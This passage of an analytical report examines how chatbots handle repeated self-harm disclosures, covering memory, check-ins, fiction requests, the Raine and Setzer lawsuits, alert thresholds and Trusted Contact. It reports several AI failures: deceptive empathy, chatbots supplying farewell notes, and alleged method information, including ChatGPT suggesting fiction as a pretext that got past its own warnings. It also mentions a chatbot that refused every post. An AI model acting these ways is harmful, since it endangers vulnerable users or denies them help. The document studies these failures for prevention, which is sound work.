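OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to remember health details unless the user asks. Two audits of its older memory system suggest this often failed. Dash and colleagues found that 96% of memories were saved without a request, and 35% of users with saved memories had health information among them. Zaman and Hoque examined 7,051 memories from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found that about 95% were saved without a request. Some of these memories recorded a passing symptom as a lasting trait.

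Zaman and Hoque report that 41% of the memories contained health information. But they gave 82% of all memories the lowest risk score, which they reserved for text with no personal health data, so the true share is probably closer to 18%. Very sensitive entries seem to be rarer. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella counted 84 highly sensitive memories across 46 users, a category that included active mental health crises.

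OpenAI's rule protects privacy but reduces continuity between conversations. If ChatGPT had followed it perfectly, Dana would have lost her plan unless she had thought to say "remember this". Most simply, the chatbot could ask her whether to keep the plan for next time. In *A Conditional Companion* (2026), a study of people with mental health disorders who use chatbots, one participant liked being remembered but said, "I'd want to choose what it keeps". Zaman and Hoque suggest a small notice whenever the system saves something about health, with buttons to undo or edit it, and separate settings for different subjects. Dana could then keep her plan without letting the system store everything else she says about her health.

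These choices matter because chat records lack the legal protection that American medical records have, as Saltz and Leibowicz point out. A partner who shares the user's tablet might also find the chats.

Fully deleting a memory can be difficult. According to OpenAI's help page, a saved memory can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from. To remove the information fully, a user may have to look through saved memories, the memory summary, old chats, files and connected apps. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days. The newer system lets users review and correct a summary, but Zaman and Hoque report that by September 2026 it no longer showed individual entries by default.

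OpenAI's announcement of safety summaries doesn't say whether users can see or delete them. On balance, users should be able to read and dispute such notes, because they can't correct a note they can't see, and people who suspect that a chatbot keeps a hidden file on them may stop disclosing. But someone in danger could delete a note and then ask for something harmful, so deletion could perhaps take effect only after a few days, which is longer than most severe spells of suicidal intent last.

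### Remembering a crisis without mentioning it

Min and colleagues also tested how an assistant uses its memory. They used chat histories donated by 22 people to create simulated users, each of whom had 60 sessions with the assistant. Halfway through, most of the simulated users had a crisis involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety. Some never mentioned it again, and others returned to it up to three times. AI judges then compared the assistant's replies with guidance from clinicians.

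Bad advice appeared in about 2% of sessions, but missing support was much more common. When the user never returned to the crisis, the assistant left out something the clinicians expected in 59% of the sessions judged for suicidal thoughts and 61% of those judged for self-harm. When the user did return to it, the figures were 31% and 38%. The most common gaps were failing to follow up and failing to plan next steps. So the assistant had a record of the crisis but often waited for the user to mention it.

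More follow-up wouldn't necessarily be better, because the assistant also sometimes rushed people. It gave advice the user wasn't ready for in 7.4% of cases after a crisis, compared with 2.3% in matched calm stretches. The rate was highest, at 18%, when a user returned to the crisis but had made no progress. Someone who is barely coping may hear "have you found a therapist yet?" as a reproach. Min and colleagues say their findings don't support more intervention by default.

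The study tested one open model, Gemma 4, with a memory the researchers designed, and used scripts instead of real crises. Commercial chatbots may do better or worse, but their developers could run the same test.

### Can software send a caring contact?

A user who stops writing for ten days after losing his job may be feeling better, may have switched to another app, or may be in danger. Min and colleagues suggest that a check-in could reduce the risk of relapse or be an unwanted reminder of a bad time. Brief contacts from people and services seem to prevent some suicide attempts, but Laura Hemming, writing for The Mental Elf, notes that we still know surprisingly little about why. Whether software could do the same depends on why these contacts work.

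Motto thought it helped people to know that someone remembered them. If he was right, a message that Owen knows is automatic should help him little, because nobody has thought of him, and the same words from a counsellor he has met should work much better.

Contact may instead help by giving people a route back to care. The doctors who signed the Tehran postcards, for example, promised to answer any reply. Software could offer such a route only if Owen's reply reached someone who could help. In the pooled trials, brief contacts didn't clearly get more people into treatment, which counts slightly against this explanation, but the estimate was very imprecise.

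If the messages work as practical prompts, their content should matter more than who sends them. "It's Sunday, is your brother cooking?" should help Dana more than "thinking of you", and a chatbot that remembers her plan could easily write it. But Motto's letters gave no practical advice, so practical prompting can't explain his result.

A trial could send identical messages from software and from a named person, and compare both with no message. Until someone runs that trial, a company that wants to offer check-ins should ask Owen on a good day whether he would like one, how long a silence should prompt it, and what it should say. The message shouldn't reveal anything on a locked screen or require an answer. It also shouldn't be written to get him back into the app, because that would make it closer to advertising than to Motto's letters.

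### Deceptive empathy

It would be untrue for a chatbot to tell a user "I've been worried about you" when it has only counted ten days without a login. Researchers call this deceptive empathy, meaning language that implies human understanding, care or presence that the system doesn't have.

In *Deceptive Empathy in Large Language Model Responses to Suicide-Related Disclosures*, Keskin, Park and Bozkurt (2026) gave eight free chatbots 20 high-risk posts from an online suicide forum. Three coders found deceptive empathy in 96 (60%) of the 159 replies they could assess. Three chatbots used it in every reply, and one never did, but only because it refused to answer any of the posts.

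So a chatbot can score perfectly on this measure and still be useless to someone in distress. The study also didn't test whether the language harmed anyone, and some people may find it comforting even though they know it comes from a machine. The risk is probably greater over months, because a user may come to rely on a relationship that the chatbot has misdescribed. Honest wording can still be kind, as in "You told me Sundays are hard, and your plan is here if you want it."

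### Emotional dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes a trial in which researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. Those who used it more tended to end up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the researchers didn't randomise how much people used it, so lonely people may have used it more to begin with.

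The researchers did randomise what people talked about. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but tended to make them less dependent on the chatbot. This is some evidence against the idea that talking about feelings makes people dependent, though the trial wasn't about people who harm themselves. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas and colleagues, 2026) found in separate studies that companion chatbots eased loneliness over a week. Both findings could be true if a chatbot relieves loneliness in the short term but gradually replaces other company.

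OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) introduced a benchmark for emotional reliance. The benchmark is useful, but it tests replies, so it can't show whether Owen is seeing less of his friends. Memory may add to the problem, and Saltz and Leibowicz warn that it can deepen what they call pseudo-relationships. But memory could also help a chatbot notice such a change. If Owen mentioned three friends in the spring and none since August, the chatbot could ask about them.

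### When the model changes or the account closes

A company can also end the relationship without meaning to. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and some users said they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers within days, then withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026. When the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, the researcher Jaime Banks surveyed its users and found that some grieved as they would for a person. There seems to be no research on whether such losses lead to self-harm, but they could be especially hard on someone who already expects to be abandoned.

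A new model can read the notes an earlier model stored, but it may respond to them differently. OpenAI says it tested safety summaries on several models for this reason. Before switching users to a new model, other companies could check that it uses existing safety plans properly and tell the users about the switch.

Closing an account is worse, because the user may also lose the system's notes. Zaman and Hoque believe that ChatGPT's current data export leaves out memories, so a user might have no copy of what the system had stored. A company should let people download a safety plan separately, including for a while after it closes their account. Dana would still have her plan, because it is on her phone's lock screen.

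## What if the user says it is only a story?

When a user who has disclosed self-harm later asks for a story, role-play or other creative work about it, the chatbot has to decide whether the earlier disclosure matters. Most requests for fiction about self-harm are probably harmless, and refusing them all would shut out novelists, students and people who write to cope. But the request alone rarely shows who is asking. The most workable approach is for the chatbot to withhold dangerous detail from everyone, in fiction and outside it, and to use what it knows about the user to decide how to handle the rest of the request.

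### Why people ask

Suicide is a subject of *Hamlet* and *Anna Karenina*, and a pupil who wants help writing a scene in the style of either is usually doing homework. People bereaved by suicide write about it, and so do people who harm themselves. Hooley and colleagues (2018) asked 144 people who self-injured to do one of three kinds of daily online writing for four weeks. Self-injury fell in all three groups, but because everyone wrote, we can't tell from the trial whether writing was the reason.

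Fiction also lets people say what they can't say directly. A boy who has told nobody about his thoughts may find it easier to write that a character wants to disappear. If the chatbot refuses the story, it also rejects his first disclosure, and he may not try again.

Other users call a request fiction to obtain something the chatbot would otherwise refuse. Ryan McBain, who studies chatbots at the research institute RAND, doubts that such pretexts are common in real use, according to an Associated Press story carried by TribLive. This is an informed guess that would be hard to check, because people who use a pretext don't say so. Someone might also start a story in earnest and, on a worse night, use it to ask about a method.

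Reading the story more closely can only partly show whether the user is at risk. Morrin (2026) points out in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that two users can write similar things in very different states of mind, and that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say least. A contented novelist may write a bleaker, more vivid story than someone in danger.

### Help and harm in the same reply

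Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that Transluce measured 14 behaviours related to mental health, and Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots* puts the number of model versions tested at 77. OpenAI and Anthropic scanned real chats and sent Transluce anonymised patterns from them, which helped make the simulated users more realistic.

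Recent models very rarely encouraged suicide outright, but most were too willing to help with suicide-related creative writing and farewell notes, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. They often urged the user to seek support but still supplied the text in the same reply. Axios describes this as an improvement on older systems, which were more likely to produce harmful text without expressing concern.

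Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, also described a case from outside the simulations. A friend showed her a story about suicide that Claude had been writing, which included a prediction of how Schwettmann might react. One anecdote can't show how often this happens, but it suggests a useful warning sign. If a story includes the user's real friends, it may be about the user's own life.

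All of Transluce's simulated users were unwell, so the evaluation can't show how a model treats a healthy novelist. A model that refused every story about death would avoid this failure, but it would be useless to most people who ask for one. A fairer test would have both kinds of user make identical requests and would count unnecessary refusals as well as harmful replies.

### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. In August, his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to the encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*, which summarises their complaint, he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding suicidal thoughts by November. The parents allege that from January the chatbot gave him information about methods, and that it later discouraged him from telling his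 mother and helped him draft a note. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages but the company did nothing.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. In a court filing, the company says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports. The company also says he had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, found information elsewhere, and told the chatbot that people he reached out to had ignored him. It argues that he got past the chatbot's warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, including fiction, and that its terms of use prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm. But eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that the chatbot itself had suggested fiction as a reason.

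Parts of the two accounts are compatible. A chatbot can refer someone to help 100 times and still give them what it should have withheld, and Transluce later found this mixture in its simulations. The two sides disagree most about what caused the death, and excerpts from a chat log can't settle that.

The dispute over who thought of the fictional explanation may matter in court, but either version should worry a designer. If the parents' account of the replies is right, a cover story affected them more than months of disclosures did. A refusal also shouldn't tell the user which explanation would have produced a different answer. The terms of use may help OpenAI legally, but they can't replace a safeguard, because the people who most need one are breaking them.

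At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 lawsuits about ChatGPT and mental health, including the Raines', according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in August. The families, whose allegations remain unproven, were still fighting OpenAI in court on 1 December, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* appeared.

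### When the relationship itself is role-play

On a companion app, the fictional frame is there from the start because the user is talking to a character. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, became romantically attached to a character on Character.AI and died by suicide in 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google (Fortune, 2025).

Her lawsuit alleges that he had told the character about suicidal thoughts, and that the character told him to "come home" to it. To someone who has disclosed such thoughts, that line could sound like an invitation to die. But it is an ordinary line in a love story, and a filter that looks for words about suicide would probably let it through.

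The defendants argued that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", as the Daily Journal reported. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case will not establish how far a company can defend harmful replies as fiction. By then, Character.AI had stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters.

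Adults still have them, so a companion needs a way to respond when a user seems to mean what they say in a scene. If it stays in character, someone in danger is left relying on a person who doesn't exist. If it drops the character and shows only an emergency message, the user may feel that the character they confided in has left. Morrin notes that patients tend to do worse when therapy ends too early or against their wishes, though patients who are doing badly may also be more likely to leave.

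The best compromise is probably for the companion to step out of the story but stay warm. It could say that it is an AI, ask whether the user, rather than the character, is thinking of killing themselves, and then keep talking with them. Nobody seems to have tested this against staying in character, even though the same question arises whenever someone has ChatGPT play a part, as Sophie Rottenberg did with Harry.

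### What stories about suicide do to people

The strongest evidence of harm comes from studies of news reports. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues (2020) pooled such studies and found that suicides rose by 13% in the weeks or months after coverage of a celebrity's suicide. When the reports named the method, deaths by that method rose by 30%. The studies were observational, but the larger rise in deaths by the named method is hard to explain if the coverage had no influence.

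Fiction can have a similar effect. Hawton and colleagues (1999) found that hospital visits for self-poisoning rose by 17% in the week after a British hospital drama showed a character's self-poisoning. The evidence on the Netflix series *13 Reasons Why* is more disputed. Bridge and colleagues (2020) found that suicides among Americans aged 10 to 17 were 29% higher than expected in the month after its release. Romer (2020) reanalysed the data, allowing for the existing upward trend, and found no clear effect. The rise among boys had begun before the series came out.

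Till and colleagues (2015) avoided the problem of trends by randomly assigning 95 adults to watch one of three films. After a film that ended with the main character's suicide, suicidal feelings increased among viewers who had scored higher for them beforehand. The study was small and needs repeating, but it suggests that a story that is safe for one person can be risky for another.

Stories can also help. In a 2010 study of Austrian newspaper reports, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that suicide rates tended to fall after articles about people who had thought of suicide and found another way to cope. They called this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* whom three boys talk out of suicide. Newspapers don't publish such articles at random, so the study couldn't establish that the articles caused the fall. In a 2022 meta-analysis of trials, the same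 group found that stories of hope and recovery reduced suicidal ideation by about 0.2 standard deviations, roughly what Homan and colleagues found for brief interventions. The stories had no clear effect on people's willingness to seek help.

Franz and colleagues (2022) tested an intervention that a chatbot could easily copy. They recruited 528 adults with suicidal thoughts and had half of them read, every day for two weeks, a first-person account of living through such thoughts. The readers had weaker suicidal thoughts than people on a waiting list, apparently in part because they recognised their own experience in the accounts. The study had no other comparison group, and it does not show that the accounts prevent attempts.

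Real people wrote those accounts. If a chatbot invented one and presented it as true, it would deceive the reader, who might feel more alone than before on finding out. A company could instead license real accounts and let the chatbot offer them. All of these studies also tested stories made for an audience. A chatbot writes for one person, who can keep asking for darker versions, so the harm could be greater than anything found with films.

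### What companies allow

In September 2025, Altman set out different rules for adults and teenagers. ChatGPT shouldn't by default give anyone instructions for suicide, but it should help an adult who wants to write a story that depicts one. It shouldn't discuss suicide or self-harm with users under 18, even in creative writing. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, draws no such line. Under it, Claude should weigh the value of creative work against the chance that someone is using it to obtain something harmful.

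Meta gives developers a filter for responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" self-harm, according to Saltz and Leibowicz. That wording would allow a sad story that does none of these. It is less clear whether it would stop a farewell letter, which gives no instructions but might still help someone prepare to die.

OpenAI's rule for adults is sensible for a novelist, but by itself it doesn't distinguish a novelist from an adult who disclosed suicidal thoughts last week. The rule for teenagers is safer in that respect, but it would also block the boy who writes about Finn. If a company wants its AI to refuse such stories to teenagers, the AI should at least ask how the user is doing when it refuses.

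### The same scene for two people

Marta is writing a novel about a family after a suicide. She has worked on it with a chatbot for two months and has never said anything that suggests she is at risk. She asks for a scene in which a woman writes to her brother on the night she means to die.

The chatbot should write the scene, which can include the woman's anger, the letter's false starts and what she can't bring herself to tell him. It should leave out how she intends to die, as many published novels do. If Marta asks for a realistic method, the chatbot should decline, explain that it does so for everyone, and offer to make the scene convincing in other ways. She could also ask Samaritans, which advises writers on portraying suicide. Her scene loses a little accuracy, but the rule protects anyone who later asks for the same detail under a more convincing pretext.

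Dana, who told the chatbot last Sunday that the thoughts were back, sends the same request. In her version, the brother cooks on Sundays.

The chatbot shouldn't write this letter, because Dana could use it as her own farewell note whatever heading it had. It could say, "You told me last week that the thoughts were back, and this brother sounds a lot like yours. Is some of this about you tonight?" If she says yes, the story can wait while they discuss her safety plan and who could be with her. If she says it's only a story, the chatbot can still decline to write the letter without accusing her of lying. It can help with another part of the story, such as the brother's kitchen or what he would say if the woman rang him.

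The AI could also offer a version in which the woman gets through the night. It shouldn't insist on one, because Dana might feel that only cheerful writing is welcome, and because the trials tested reading such stories, not writing them.

### The cost of suspecting Marta

Suppose that 1,000 adults ask for Marta's scene and that 50 of them are thinking about suicide. A chatbot that suspects everyone will be wrong 950 times. Now suppose that 30 of those 50 have recently told the chatbot about their thoughts, and that 19 of the other 950 also made a recent disclosure but now feel better. Of the 49 people with a recent disclosure, 61% are thinking about suicide, compared with about 2% of the rest. The numbers are invented, but they show why a user's history is much stronger evidence of risk than the request alone.

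The history would still miss 20 of the 50 people at risk. Some will have told nobody, and others will have opened a new account. The chatbot has no reason to treat these people differently from Marta, so the rule about methods has to apply to everyone.

If the chatbot answered Marta with an emergency message and a list of screening questions, she might be annoyed and take her novel to a system with weaker safeguards. If she was writing because her own brother had died, the reply could hurt her badly. She might also learn to hide anything personal from the chatbot. These harms are mostly small, but they would affect nearly everyone who asked.

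An unnecessary question does much less harm than an unnecessary refusal, so the chatbot can ask one on weaker evidence. It could ask "What draws you to this scene?", as an editor might. Marta can answer in a sentence about her plot, and someone who was hoping to be asked can say more. The chatbot should ask once and then get on with the work, but it should ask again if something changes, such as Marta's narrator taking on Marta's own job, street and sister's name.

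Last week's disclosure also shouldn't count against Dana forever. If she has been well for two years and is writing a novel about that winter, she should get the same help as Marta. If she wants the letter scene then, the chatbot could reasonably write it after asking how it feels to write about that time.

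## When should someone else be told?

If Dana says that her story is about tonight, the chatbot can keep talking to her, but another person may also need to know. A user could die if someone is told too late, but telling someone too readily breaks a confidence and may teach people to hide their thoughts from the chatbot. For most disclosures, including most persistent ones, the chatbot should ask a question, work on a safety plan with the user and offer to involve someone. The case for the company alerting another person itself is strongest when the user has chosen that person in advance and something has changed, such as a new plan for self-harm or a stronger intent.

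### From a question to an ambulance

Members of the public can learn QPR ("question, persuade, refer"), a method for asking someone whether they are thinking of hurting themselves, persuading them to accept help and directing them to it. One person whom Saltz and Leibowicz consulted asked whether a chatbot could do the same. That would cover the first three steps below, and the other four bring in someone who wasn't in the conversation.

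| Step | When to take it | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask directly about suicide | The meaning is unclear, or something differs from the person's usual pattern | Trials in which asking did no apparent harm |
| Work on a safety plan | The person has suicidal thoughts but doesn't mean to act now | Trials of plans with follow-up calls, run by clinicians |
| Offer to connect the user to a person | The thoughts are stronger than usual, or the plan isn't helping | Research on warm handoffs between professionals |
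| Have a trained person review the chat | The user mentions a plan, intent or preparations | Judgement |
| Alert someone the user chose | The reviewer agrees that the danger is serious | Judgement, and evidence that social connection protects people |
| Alert a parent | The same, for a teenager | Judgement |
| Contact emergency services | The user is acting or about to act, and can't or won't call | Clinical practice and judgement |

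Someone else should be told when a person discloses plans, intent or preparations, because these suggest that the person may act soon. Clinicians make similar distinctions with the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which lets different services describe severity in the same terms. But Saltz and Leibowicz report a debate about whether anyone should assign risk levels. Nobody can reliably predict who will die by suicide, so an alert should be based on what the person is saying or doing now.

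The steps also don't have to happen in order. If someone has just badly injured themselves, the chatbot should urge them to call an ambulance before it discusses warning signs. According to OpenAI's advice to users, even crisis lines, which can contact emergency services themselves, try to work with the caller first.

### The same words on the sixtieth night

On about sixty nights, Owen has written that he doesn't see the point of being here, with no plan or wish to act. On another such night, the chatbot should take only the first three steps. If it alerted his sister every time, she would learn something important from the first alert but very little from the next fifty-nine, and she might stop reading them before an important one arrived.

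Sixty nights without improvement show that whatever help he is getting isn't enough. It is probably best for the chatbot to raise this with him on a calm afternoon. It could ask whether his sister or doctor knows, and offer to help him write to one of them. He would then decide what to say, and they could ask him questions, which they can't do with an automated alert.

Suppose a man has been talking to a chatbot about self-harm, and in week thirty-one he loses his job and finds a new home for his dog. He hasn't mentioned a plan, but giving away a pet can be a way of preparing for suicide. The chatbot should ask him directly whether he means to kill himself and whether he has decided how or when, without asking for details of a method. If he says yes, a trained person should review the conversation at once. If he changes the subject, a review is still reasonable, because losing his job and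 giving away his dog are warning signs whether or not he answers.

A person who injures themselves every week with no wish to die needs a different threshold. For them, the important changes are an injury that needs medical care, self-harm that becomes more frequent or severe, and a first mention of wanting to die.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that 1,000,000 users disclose self-harm or suicidal thoughts and that 1,000 of them are in immediate danger. A detector flags 90% of those in danger (its sensitivity) and does not flag 95% of the others (its specificity). These numbers are invented, but that accuracy would be respectable for a real detector.

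| | In immediate danger | Not in immediate danger | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who disclose | 1,000 | 999,000 | – |
| Flagged by one check | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| Flagged by both checks | 810 | about 2,500 | 24% |

After one check, fewer than 2% of the flags are correct. A second, equally accurate check raises that to about 24%, but it also misses another 90 people, bringing the total missed to 190 of the 1,000 in danger.

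The second check helps this much only if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. Two programs that read the same words will often make the same mistake about a grim joke or a scene from a novel. If the second program always agreed with the first, the share of correct flags would stay at 1.8%. Asking the user directly is a better second check because it produces new information, although a frightened person may not answer truthfully. Knowing the person's usual pattern also helps.

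Human reviewers can also do the second check, but the company would need many of them. At ten minutes each, the 50,850 flags from the first check would take 8,475 hours to review. If all the flags arrived in one week, that would require about 212 full-time reviewers.

How accurate a flag must be depends on what happens next. Let *p* be the chance that a flag is correct, *B* the good that a correct alert does and *H* the harm that a mistaken one does. An alert does more good than harm on average when:

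*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, or equivalently *p* > *H* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

If a mistaken message to a friend does a tenth as much harm as a correct one does good, *p* must be above 9%, which takes two checks. If a mistaken police visit does half as much harm as a correct one does good, *p* must be above 33%, and two checks aren't enough to reach that. Nobody has measured *B* or *H* for chatbots, so these thresholds are only illustrations. They show how the same evidence could justify a message to Owen's sister but not a police visit.

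The longer someone keeps disclosing self-harm, the more likely they are to be falsely flagged at least once. With a 5% chance of a false flag each night, Owen would have a 95% chance of at least one in sixty nights. If two independent checks, each with that error rate, both had to flag him, this would fall to about 14%. Both figures depend on errors being independent from night to night, but if one of Owen's habitual phrases sets off the detector, it may do so every time he uses it.

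### Errors in 20,000 real conversations

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) looked for missed risk in 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot from Slingshot AI, which employs four of the paper's six authors. Ash has two safeguards: the model can offer crisis resources in its reply, and a separate classifier can show a banner. An AI judge read each conversation four times, and clinical psychologists then reviewed those that the judge flagged but the classifier did not.

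The psychologists found 80 conversations in which the classifier had missed a real risk. In 77 of them, the model had offered crisis resources anyway. The other three concerned non-suicidal self-injury. In one of these, the user wrote that talking to Ash had made an urge to injure themselves go away. They had received crisis resources a week earlier and got them again three days later. It is hard to call this conversation a failure, but a rule that required a hotline number in every conversation would count it as one.

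The AI judge flagged 800 conversations, and the classifier had caught 456 of them. If all 456 involved a real risk, the classifier caught 85% of the real cases among the 800. The true figure may be lower, because the psychologists didn't check the 456. They also didn't see conversations that the judge hadn't flagged, so the 80 missed cases they found are a minimum.

The audit also shows how a threshold affects false alarms. In the first 10,000 conversations, the psychologists reviewed any conversation that the judge flagged at least once in four readings, and they found no risk in 231 of 276 cases (84%). In the second 10,000, they reviewed only conversations flagged at least three times, and they found no risk in 33 of 68 (49%). The stricter rule probably explains much of the improvement, though the two batches came from different months. The rule may also have missed some real cases.

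Stamatis and colleagues didn't measure how often the live classifier flagged people who were not at risk. They argue that false positives do much less damage with an AI than in clinical care, where one might lead to an inappropriate hospital stay. That argument is reasonable for a banner the user can ignore, but a company that planned to alert a friend or parent would need to measure false positives first.

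One user had taught Ash a private code in which shapes and colours stood for self-harm and for how close they were to acting. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier missed it, but the model recognised the meaning and offered crisis resources. People who disclose for months may well develop such shorthand, and a detector that reads each message alone will miss it.

### Trusted Contact, step by step

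The most developed system for telling someone else is in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 7 May. It works like this:

1. An adult user opts in through the settings and names one other adult, such as a friend or relative.
2. That person gets an invitation that explains the role, and has a week to accept. If they decline or don't respond, the user can choose someone else.
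3. If automated monitoring detects a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
4. Trained staff review the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message asking them to check in. It gives the general reason and links to advice, but includes nothing from the chat.

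According to OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, human reviewers see a conversation for this purpose only if the user has had the warning. The page refers only to suicide, whereas OpenAI's announcement in May referred more broadly to users who discuss harming themselves. Someone who injures themselves with no wish to die therefore shouldn't expect the feature to alert anyone.

The advance warning is the best part of the design. It gives the user a chance to speak to their contact first, and they don't find out later that a company secretly contacted their sister. But someone who doesn't want help could remove the contact as soon as the warning appears. OpenAI says users can remove a contact at any time and mentions no exception once a review has started.

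An hour is a long time in a suicidal crisis, even if it is quick for human review. Severe spells often pass within a few hours, so an alert might arrive after the worst is over. The friend who receives it might also be asleep. OpenAI says Trusted Contact is not an emergency service. The one-hour target may also be hard to meet. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who can't keep up with disturbing messages, but it doesn't show how long Trusted Contact reviews take.

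Leaving the chat out of the alert protects the user's privacy, but the contact then can't tell how urgent the situation is. OpenAI advises contacts to find a private moment, lead with care and listen. Owen could make an alert more useful by telling his sister in advance what he would want, such as a phone call instead of a text.

### Few people seem to know about it

In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026), the reporter Rhitu Chatterjee tried to find out how users learn about Trusted Contact. ChatGPT had never mentioned it to her, her editor or several other users they asked. It didn't mention it when a colleague set up her first account either. When she asked about it by voice, the chatbot suggested that she was thinking of another app, and corrected itself only when Chatterjee insisted.

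OpenAI told NPR that the feature doesn't yet work with voice, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who types about suicidal thoughts and significant distress. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers. A handful of users is too few to show how many people know about the feature, but the new user's experience suggests that signing up doesn't include a prompt about it.

Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to everyone before an emergency. Ursula Whiteside, the psychologist who read Sophie Rottenberg's log, found it simple to set up but thought it might be harder for someone who was very upset. In focus groups she and her colleagues ran earlier in the year, people who had lived with suicidal thoughts asked for an option like this that they could set up while thinking clearly.

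Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, was more doubtful about people who have never told anyone. They often believe they are a burden, and a chatbot may not be able to help them overcome that belief. She also said a chatbot can't replace a trained clinician's work with a patient to identify the right contact. Still, she saw the feature as another chance for human connection.

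Lockman's doubt applies to many people who repeatedly disclose self-harm. Rottenberg told ChatGPT what she had kept from her parents, her best friend and her therapist, so she may well not have named any of them. A safety plan might be a gentler way to raise the subject, since its fourth step already involves listing people the user could turn to for help. Once the user has written down a name, the chatbot could explain Trusted Contact and ask whether they would like to invite that person.

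### Alerts to parents

A teenager can't choose a trusted contact in ChatGPT, but a parent whose account is linked to the teenager's can get an alert. OpenAI introduced these alerts in September 2025, and in August 2026 it announced alerts about eating disorders as part of ChatGPT for Teens.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (Common Sense Media, October 2026) found that no parent alerts were sent when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts with linked parents. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of such conversations. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. The institute gets some of its funding from AI companies, including makers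 of products it evaluates.

A parent doesn't need a separate alert for every message, so the lack of alerts on the new accounts is more worrying than getting only two for 450 prompts. The Youth AI Safety Institute infers that alerts depend on an account's history rather than how serious a message is. A history of disclosures makes a flag more likely to be correct, so OpenAI may have had a good reason to use it. But if the system requires a history, it will miss a teenager who describes a plan on the first day. The testers also found that accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage version, even after the user claimed to be 13.

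Parents are not always the right people to tell. A teenager may be suicidal because of what happens at home. Teenagers who expect an alert can also open an account that their parents don't know about. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* anticipated in September 2025 that it might be hard to persuade teenagers to link their accounts with their parents'. It would probably help to let teenagers name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, and to show them in advance exactly what an alert contains.

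Saltz and Leibowicz's comparison lists no feature at Google, xAI or Anthropic that alerts a person the user has chosen. In February 2026, Google had parental controls for Gemini, xAI had a "Kid's Mode" for Grok, and Anthropic limited Claude to adults. Character.AI introduced parental controls in March 2025, according to Axios.

### Does any company call the police?

OpenAI said in 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to police, because ChatGPT conversations are so private. It allowed referrals when someone posed an imminent threat to others. As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that referred self-harm cases to law enforcement.

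On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 law enforcement referrals in the third quarter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that the company gave no breakdown, so it is unclear whether any referral concerned self-harm. The announcement was mostly about violence towards others.

The roughly 200 referrals are too few for OpenAI to be routinely reporting users in immediate danger, though it may have made exceptions. NPR estimated from OpenAI's data that about 1.35 million users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If only one in a thousand of them were in immediate danger, that would be about 17,500 cases a quarter. Even if all the referrals had concerned self-harm, they would cover only about 1% of those cases.

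Clinicians have a duty to break confidentiality when a patient is in imminent danger, and Saltz and Leibowicz ask whether an AI should do the same. A clinician has usually met the patient and can ask more questions before deciding, whereas a company starts with a flag that is probably wrong and may not know where the user is. A police visit can also cause harm, so the threshold for requesting one should be much higher than for messaging a friend.

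### What the law requires

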